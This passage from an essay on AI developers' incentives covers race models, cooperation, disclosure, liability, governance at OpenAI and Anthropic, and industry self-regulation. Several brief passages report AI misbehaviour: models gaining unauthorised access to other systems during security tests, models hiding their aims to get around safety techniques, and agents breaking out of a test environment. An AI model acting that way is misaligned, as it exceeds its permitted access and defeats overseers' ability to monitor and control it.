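Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

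| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer or leaves the risk unchanged. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first against four competitors than against one.

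Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival just behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so it can be completely safe only if its lead is large enough. Public information is worse than private information when enmity is high and skill matters, but it can be better when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the bottom two rows show.

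In the model, the damage comes from teams knowing who is ahead. Public rankings of the most capable AI systems are closer to that kind of information than safety test results are. The finding is not an argument against publishing safety tests, because no team in the model can show the others how careful it is being.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a single prize, while real companies release new AI models every few months and several can make money at once. The model would fit better if a small lead in AI research did grow by itself. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested adding a government regulator. The commenter also pointed out that a team might need some safety just to build something effective, which is close to Huang's view.

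The model adds something to the critics' argument, because its teams cut their precautions to avoid losing, even though a disaster is the worst outcome for them. In the worked example, the $50 billion company released its AI model early even though no rival was close behind. Competition and harm to outsiders can each lead to too little safety, so disproving one explanation does not rule out the other.

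### When it is rational to cooperate

Armstrong and colleagues mostly calculated what happens when teams choose separately, though they recommended building trust and merging projects. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make companies choose to be careful together. They identified five helpful conditions:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to be careful.
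- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- **Low exposure:** a company loses little if it is careful and the others are not.
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by rushing while the others are careful.
- **Shared downside:** all of them do badly if everyone rushes.

An invented example with two companies shows how the conditions work together. If both are careful, each gets 3 points, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the company that rushes gets 2.5. A company does better by being careful if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will be careful too. Changing any one of the four payoffs by half a point, in the direction given in the list, lowers that threshold to one half.

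If rushing alone earned 4 points, however, a company would do better by rushing no matter what it expected the other to do, and trust would make no difference. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and pessimists about AI companies tend to assume that it describes the industry. Askell and colleagues thought some of that pessimism rested on mistakes. Companies may focus too much on who is ahead and too little on what they all could gain or lose, or may believe that their interests conflict more than they do. Correcting those mistakes would make cooperation easier, perhaps especially between countries.

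This fits the race model better than it first appears to. A team becomes less careful when it knows a rival is close behind, but it could become more careful if it learns that the rival also dreads an accident. It is harder to tell how much of the conflict comes from misunderstanding. If a company that gets ahead could stay ahead for good, rushing has a real advantage, and better information would confirm it. Companies would then need different incentives, such as a fine for rushing or a rule that stops their rivals from rushing too.

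Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, can also hinder a joint slowdown. Dina reported that Huang said it was new to him for chief executives to seek relief from antitrust and product liability law in order to control their own speed. An antitrust exemption could let companies make a safety agreement, though they might also use it to keep out newcomers. Relief from product liability, however, would make an early release more attractive by reducing what an accident costs the company.

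### What customers and investors can see

Business customers can test a model before they buy it, and Anthropic has warned investors about its risks at length. Ortutay reports that 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, which outsiders might otherwise have learned later or not at all. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist, praised this kind of openness as a strength of American stock markets.

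An investor can't tell from a list of risks, though, whether Anthropic is more likely than OpenAI to have a serious accident. Readers also disagreed about the tone. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in history, while Mowshowitz thought the company had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business.

Even an honest company may be unable to tell investors and customers how safe its models are, because it may not know. Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Nolan also reported the company's warning that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, since models do a growing share of that work.

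A company's record is also weak evidence of how well it prevents rare accidents. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of an accident at each release, or careless, with a 2% chance. A careless company has more than a one-in-three chance of making 50 releases without an accident, so after seeing such a record, the observer should still think there is a 38% chance that the company is careless. A careless company will also have released its products sooner than a careful one.

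Share prices also can't effectively penalise a company for a risk to everybody, though they can reflect the risk of an accident that ruins one company and leaves its shareholders alive. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published in September, Semafor's business team wondered how lawyers would present the risk of ending civilisation to people buying shares. The disclosure doesn't seem to have put buyers off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November, and they opened 34% higher. Buyers may have thought the warnings exaggerated, but even an investor who believed them would have had little reason to pay less, because her government bonds would also be worthless if AI killed everyone.

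### Reputation, liability and insurance

The best argument that profit rewards safety is that buyers of ordinary AI products want them to be safe. A bank will pay more for a customer service AI that doesn't invent interest rates or leak account details. The profit motive probably corrects faults like these better than a regulator would, because customers see them quickly and can leave, and the company learns of them from thousands of complaints. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on it.

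Reputation is a less reliable incentive for safety when the harm is rare or falls on someone other than the customer. A bank that uses a company's AI model may never hear about a criminal who used the same model to break into a hospital's computers. If it does, it may still renew its contract because the model works well for the bank.

Liability can deal with harm to people who are not customers. Huang told Klein that companies that sell unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If courts made the company in the worked example pay for all $200 billion of damage, and it had the money, its calculation would match society's and it would wait. A large part of liability's appeal is that nobody would have to inspect the company or write detailed rules for it.

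Liability works only to the extent that courts can establish who caused the harm and the company can pay. A trial may also come years after the people who made the decision have collected their bonuses and left. And liability for selling a product doesn't prevent harm during development, before the company has sold anything. The agents that OpenAI lost control of in 2026 had broken out of a test environment, so not releasing the product would not have prevented the incident.

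Huang said that if the companies cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also supports outside safety auditors. These positions are sensible, but they are in tension with his claim that safety and leadership don't conflict, because if profits gave companies enough reason to be safe, they would not need the threat of a shutdown.

Insurance can reinforce the incentive for safety that liability creates. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to ask about precautions and to charge careless companies more. For common losses, insurance could turn a distant risk into a yearly expense that managers notice. But it can also make a company less careful if the premium doesn't depend on the company's precautions.

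Anthropic has warned that a single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers have records of roughly how many houses burn down each year, but no comparable records for catastrophic AI accidents. If they cover losses only up to a limit, no insurer checks an AI company's precautions against larger ones.

Suppliers could apply pressure too. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that he would stop selling chips to a customer that was building unsafe AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026). He said he would talk to the company first, and he still considered current fears overblown. Losing its chip supply would badly hurt an AI company, so the threat could be strong. But Nvidia would have to decide for itself that a large customer was dangerous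 and then give up that customer's business, and it makes more money when customers build faster.

Pope Leo XIV had said he was sceptical of Nvidia's safety announcements because Jensen Huang had argued against limits and government regulation. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang replied by pointing to the safety software Nvidia gives away and told Fortune that "we all care about the same thing". He may well be right, but the critics' argument requires only that caution costs a company more than it gets back, even if nobody wants an accident.

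### Whether companies invest too little

The argument that profit conflicts with safety is much stronger for rare catastrophes than for everyday faults. A company has good commercial reasons to fix an error that annoys a million customers. It has weaker reasons to spend $1 billion on lowering the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, since it will probably never find out whether the money made any difference. A company could therefore be excellent at fixing everyday faults but poor at preventing catastrophes, and still get few complaints from its customers.

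Even for catastrophes, the conclusion doesn't always follow, because delay can hurt outsiders too. Amodei wrote in his essay that refusing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits". Suppose waiting a few months costs the company $1 billion, none of which goes to a rival, and costs users $1.5 billion in lost benefits, for example because medical research starts later. The total of $2.5 billion is more than the $2 billion that the wait is worth, so the company should release its model without waiting.

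This is a strong objection to delay in general, since companies rarely collect the full value of what they invent. It is weaker when users can turn to a similar model in the meantime. It also weakens as the possible accident gets worse, because most users who wait get the benefits a few months late, while people who die in an accident lose everything. The objection does not apply to precautions that barely affect users, such as better security on a company's own computers.

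Companies may also care about more than profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose. In the worked example, directors who took that duty seriously could count all $200 billion of damage and wait, even if an accident would cost the company only $50 billion. Waiting would cost shareholders an expected $0.5 billion. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says the real test comes if public benefit "becomes costly".

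## Ownership and board structures meant to protect safety

The directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, does not specify how much weight to give either. Directors could give profit a third of the weight or a fifth, as Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. At Anthropic, they could also put investors first every time. A lot therefore depends on who can appoint and remove the directors.

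### Who can overrule whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive. Directors must put shareholders first, though managers can usually give up some profit for the public good without consequences if they do so modestly or occasionally. A public benefit corporation can give up large amounts of profit openly and permanently. Courts will rarely interfere, because a decision by one of its directors stands if she was informed, had no personal stake in it, and a sensible person could have approved it. Its directors owe no duty to the public, so outsiders can't sue them for neglecting the company's stated purpose.

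A nonprofit can control a company by holding the right to appoint its directors. Nobody owns a nonprofit, and its directors often choose their successors. The nonprofit may also cap what the company's investors can earn. With a cap of ten times the investment, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million, and the nonprofit would get the rest. A trust can instead hold a special share that lets it elect directors but pays no dividends.

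| Form | Who chooses the directors | Who can replace or overrule them | Who can sue over their decisions | What they must weigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders' interests first |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, unless its charter provides otherwise | Whoever chose them | Shareholders (in an unlisted company, only those with at least 2%) | Profit, the people affected and the stated purpose |
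| Company under a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, and sometimes state attorneys general | Mainly attorneys general, over the nonprofit's conduct | Depends on the company's charter |
| Capped-profit company (OpenAI from 2019) | The nonprofit's directors ran it themselves | Nobody among the investors | Mainly attorneys general | The nonprofit's mission, ahead of profit |
| Company with a trust (Anthropic) | Trustees choose a majority, shareholders the rest | Trustees, for their own choices; a large majority of shareholders can change the trust | Shareholders; some large, long-standing ones can also enforce the trust | Profit, the people affected and the stated purpose |

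A company can combine these structures. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a trust. A profit cap makes an enormous success less valuable to investors, which should weaken the incentive to race for it. But a cap changes little until profits come near it, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop an unsafe release.

### OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

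Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors had no investors to please, so they could put safety first. They soon found that donations would not pay for their plans.

In 2019 OpenAI's board moved the business and its staff into a capped-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft's commitment later grew to as much as $13 billion, for 49% of the subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors kept full control and had no duty to make money for anyone, so on paper they were free to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

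The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman, the chair, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice, and it and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company collapse, one replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

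Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to accept unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had removed Altman, also signed it. Two days later the board agreed to bring Altman back. All but one of the remaining directors left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

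OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but no way to stop employees from leaving. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article, the fact that Microsoft and an "irreplaceable labor force" succeeded in reinstating him suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted from its original commitments. Employees owned part of the profit-making arm, so they stood to lose money if it collapsed. Many may also have preferred Altman or thought the board had explained its decision badly.

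The episode involved more than a conflict between safety and profit. Worries that Altman was releasing products too hastily apparently played a part, but so did doubts about his honesty and perhaps personal dislike. The directors, for example, learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, which any board might resent.

Fried and Reiter argue that the board did "double trouble" by endangering investors and achieving the opposite of its mission. Altman stayed, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety, including Sutskever, eventually left to start rival companies. The danger to investors is clear enough, but the damage to safety is harder to establish, because those researchers might have left anyway, and a board that never challenged Altman might not have protected safety any better.

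Fried and Reiter found only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that let self-appointed guardians of a mission override investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the contract of the brand's Israeli licensee. After facing boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee what he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel forever, which the board had opposed. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

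Other mission-controlled companies have had fewer such conflicts. A trust that supports a school holds roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, but it needs Hershey's profits, so its interests largely match those of other shareholders. A safety board at an AI company may have to give up profits to do its job. Two troubled cases are too few to show that such boards usually fail, but they show that a board can have the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to carry it out.

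### OpenAI since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the nonprofit into a large shareholder without control. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. But OpenAI needed the approval of the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who insisted that the nonprofit stay in charge, and it changed its plan in May 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit origins had clearly affected a major decision, though through the power of state officials rather than the directors.

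The new structure took effect in October 2025 and removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company, Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own 47%. The Foundation appoints every director. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the Foundation can fill the empty seats as it likes.

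On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to "solely consider the Mission" and ignore profit, which goes much further than the usual duty to balance profit against other interests. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair must not sit on the company's board.

These are strong powers, but almost all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. In Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried says that Altman selected the current board. The staff could still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023. The directors also decide which causes receive the Foundation's money, and they have more to give away if the company does well.

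The attorneys general can step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they will have the will, the means or the political strength to do so. That doubt may be too strong, since the same officials forced OpenAI to change its restructuring plan. But blocking one large transaction is easier than judging every few months whether a model is safe to release. Fried and Reiter describe the committee's power to halt a release but give no example of its use.

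OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried thought this was unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to look after safety. He was more worried that OpenAI might ask them to relax the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

Musk had meanwhile sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped to found. After a three-week trial, a federal jury in Oakland found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jury deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The deadlines depended on when the alleged harm had occurred, and The American Bazaar gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022 for the three claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict and that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth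 Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The verdict removed the immediate threat that a court would undo the restructuring, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had stayed true to its original purpose. Another case between the two sides goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, but it is about whether OpenAI and Apple conspired to monopolise the chatbot market, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple has already settled.

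### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Investors and clients asked Anthropic in November 2023 whether it could suffer a crisis like OpenAI's. TIME reported that Anthropic's lawyer said it couldn't. Anthropic had set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier that year, with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

The trust cannot veto a release. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Its main power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. A trustee worried about a new model would have to persuade the other trustees, who would have to persuade or replace directors, who could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This process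 could change the company's strategy over several months, but it would be slow if a release were a week away.

The trust has not always had its majority. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust made up a majority of the board, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie. Fried and Reiter count his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, among the trust's choices, while loops assigns that seat to Chris Liddell, a former executive, but both counts give a three-to-three split.

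The trustees' expertise also matters. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research centre, and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, remarked that the trust seemed less equipped to deal with loss of control over AI than with foreign policy or economic disruption. Mowshowitz called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can hire or consult experts, but they need to recognise when a reassuring answer from the company is not good enough.

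Shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic's advisers called this a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". Fried and Reiter report that Anthropic had not published the required majority, although its advisers had said it would rise over time. Fried thinks the switch makes the trust workable, because trustees who fear being removed will not go too far.

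That should reassure investors more than people worried about safety. Fried and Reiter argue that shareholders would be unlikely to use the switch if humanity were clearly at risk, which seems right. But the difficult decisions come earlier, when the evidence is disputed, the cost of delay is obvious, and shareholders could sincerely believe the trust was overreacting.

### The founders' vote

Anthropic's October 2026 share filing gave its seven co-founders a new kind of control. A company they own holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the trust's seats on the board, leaving public shareholders with at most 49.9%. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold shares without ordinary votes.

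Anthropic's founders have a share that carries 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If no majority of them agrees on how to vote, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public shares. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. With three left, two would presumably be enough to direct its votes. The trust's own share does not expire.

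The founders' share changes who is likely to have the power to overrule the trust. In June 2026, Gioino could reasonably describe the trust as something Wall Street could veto. After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule it if they had the employees' support. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of share, Class E, which has no financial value and votes only on limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described Class E as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Anthropic's employees may therefore be able to help overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to overrule their board.

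Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and can do so without losing a say over the controlling vote. A founder with about 240 million shares had a stake worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price. Fulfilling the pledge would leave about $4 billion, which is still a strong reason to care about the share price. A higher price would also give the founders more to donate, much as OpenAI's directors have more to distribute when their company prospers.

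### What is different at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI are part of ordinary commercial groups. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX. No outside trust or nonprofit has the right to choose the directors of any of these groups. If DeepMind's leaders wanted to hold back a model, Alphabet's management could overrule them.

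Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him control of Meta, so he could delay a model for safety even if most other investors objected. Musk has similar power at SpaceX. But founder control is common among companies that make no special claims about safety. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's founder vote is therefore not evidence that the company is safer, though its trust is much rarer.

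Large commercial groups such as Google and Meta may also have an advantage that no charter provides. Their enormous advertising profits would probably let them survive a delayed model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI. They might still refuse to delay, but not because they needed the revenue.

### Freedom from shareholders, or freedom for founders

Supporters think these structures free managers to put safety first. Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Supporters are largely right about the law, because investors can't easily replace the founders for delaying a profitable model, and a public benefit corporation's directors would have little to fear from a lawsuit.

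But shareholders' votes are only one source of pressure. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but it had great influence because it could hire OpenAI's staff. Anthropic depends on a few large suppliers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of them, Broadcom, provides computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Suppliers like this can make a slowdown expensive even with few votes.

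Critics reply that under these structures, people must simply trust founders instead of shareholders. This is mostly true of Anthropic for now, because the founders have the largest vote and may be able to change the trust with their employees' help. It is still an overstatement, because the trustees choose directors whom the founders cannot simply vote out, and the trust's power will matter more if enough founders leave. The criticism is less true of OpenAI, where Altman has no controlling share and the attorneys general have already blocked one plan.

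Whether giving founders control makes the public safer depends on the founders. A careful founder with a secure voting majority could accept a costly delay that ordinary shareholders would reject. A reckless one could ignore shareholders who wanted more caution because an accident could ruin the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) similarly argues that protecting a company from demands for quick returns also concentrates authority in a small group.

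Fried said in June 2026 that Anthropic's structure had not been tested, and the founders' vote has made the trust's position less certain. A good test would be a case in which directors chosen by the trust delayed a model that the founders wanted to release, and the delay held. A delay that everyone at the company already wanted would be weak evidence of the trust's power, since the founders could have ordered it themselves. Outsiders would find it hard to recognise even a good test unless the company published how its directors had voted and why.

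Fried and Reiter also doubt that a trust at one or two companies would do society much good, because rivals without one could rush to pursue whatever those companies gave up.

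## Self-regulation and its record in other industries

A safety trust at one AI company does not bind its rivals, but rules shared by several companies might, and companies can write them without waiting for a legislature. Self-regulation means that an industry's own firms write, apply or enforce the rules on its conduct. It takes several forms, which differ most in who can punish a firm for breaking the rules.

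### From private rules to supervised bodies

The weakest arrangement is a single firm's own rules, such as an AI company's safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The firm judges its own compliance and can rewrite the rules when it likes. With an industry code, several firms agree on common rules, usually through a trade association. A government can also broker a code without passing a law, by inviting companies to sign a promise. Six developers signed such a promise with President Trump in September 2026, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

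The strongest arrangement is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists its main features as compulsory membership, industry funding, and an agency that can direct or veto what the body does. The US Congress has set up bodies of this kind for stockbrokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

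### Why a code fails without checks

In an invented example, joining a chemical industry code is worth $5 million a year to a firm because customers and officials take membership as a sign of care. Following the code costs a clean firm $1 million a year and a dirty firm $8 million. If the trade association checks its members and expels cheats, the clean firm joins and gains $4 million a year. The dirty firm would lose $3 million a year by joining and complying, so it stays out.

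If nobody checks compliance, the dirty firm can join, change nothing and collect the $5 million. The clean firm can then save $1 million by neglecting the code too, and has little reason not to if its rivals get the same credit without complying. Eventually customers learn that membership is weak evidence of good conduct.

Expelling the dirty firm would restore the value of membership, but the firm would go on polluting as a non-member. To make it clean up, somebody has to impose a penalty of more than $3 million for staying dirty. A government can do this, but a voluntary association cannot fine a firm that is free to leave. The threat of a law may be enough if firms believe it.

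Self-regulation can also work better when an accident at one firm hurts the others, because firms then have a reason to pay for inspections and put pressure on a careless member, if they have a way to do so.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, and reported on their own progress. In the programme's first decade the association required no outside verification and expelled no members for breaking the codes.

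*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tested the program's results by comparing toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. American law requires large plants to publish these emissions every year, so the study could cover plants owned by members and non-members alike. It weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

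That comparison leaves open whether members would have done even worse without the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001. For each plant, they used the characteristics of the firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join, then used that prediction to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year. The method assumes that a firm's other plants affect pollution at this one only through the decision to join, which is debatable because the same managers may run them all. Still, neither this method nor the earlier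 comparison, which worked quite differently, found any benefit from membership.

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that membership cut their likelihood by roughly two-thirds. An explosion damages the firm's own plant and frightens the public about the whole industry, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Responsible Care may therefore have worked mainly where reducing harm was already in firms' own interest.

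In the mid-2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify its members. Neither pollution study covers that period, so their bad results apply only to the programme without certification. The auditors certify a firm's management system, meaning its procedures and records, and a firm with good procedures can still run a polluting plant.

Because the law required every chemical plant to publish its emissions, researchers were able to discover that Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, was failing. No comparable measure exists for the danger an AI model poses, so an AI code could fail in the same way for years without anyone being able to show it.

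### What legal pressure adds

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Sites were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, and sites with poor records were the least likely of all.

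A credible threat of law seems to work best when regulators regularly inspect every firm, and less well when they use it to extract a promise from a particular firm. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their finding about poor records also suggests that a code may not reform the most reckless company in an industry, which is usually the one the public worries about.

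### Nuclear power

The best-known success is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies set up in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees recounts its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public against every reactor in the country.

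INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like. INPO then grades the plant, and INPO's president has told the assembled chief executives how their plants compare, so a low grade is embarrassing. It also raises the company's insurance costs. The grades are otherwise confidential so that operators can talk frankly about mistakes.

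Even so, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that INPO got results largely because the companies knew the regulator could step in if they ignored it.

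Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator was also tightening its rules over those years. Neither organization caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which by 2002 had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining.

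AI companies are also vulnerable to each other's mistakes, to some extent. Anthropic has warned investors that an accident at one company could bring a backlash against all of them. But most electricity companies in INPO's early years had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching a neighbour how to run a reactor. If an AI company lent engineers to inspect a rival, each company would reveal its most valuable secrets to the other. Reactors also changed slowly, and a regulator could close them. Without such a regulator, an AI version of INPO would have the same problem INPO had at Peach Bottom, but no way to solve it.

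### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than relying on an industry body by letting an aircraft maker's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft. The company still pays these employees, but they must act on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates this work because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself, and because the company's engineers know the aircraft best.

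Boeing's 737 MAX shows how self-regulation can go wrong. Its new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing extended MCAS to work at low speeds without telling the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn, and those staff let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

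*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 investigation by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, found that about 45 FAA staff were overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who had authority to act for the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In response, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which company employees can act for it and forbade companies to interfere with them.

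The 737 MAX crashes don't prove that delegation is always a mistake. The FAA was also delegating heavily between February 2009 and April 2018, when American passenger airlines had no accidents that killed a passenger. But delegation needs a regulator who can tell when a company has left something out, and the FAA couldn't do that with the 737 MAX.

AI companies' safety teams are in a similar position to Boeing's engineers but have fewer protections. They test their employer's models, often under a release deadline, and most owe no duty to a public agency. Aviation engineers have also refined their safety standards over decades, and investigators can usually recover a crashed aircraft's flight recorder and work out what went wrong. AI lacks both advantages, and its evaluators may not know which failures to look for.

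### Finance

Among supervised bodies, AI companies most often cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbroking firms. Thomas (2026) describes how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities for the public, so it can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees provide most of its $1.3 billion budget. That budget is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA.

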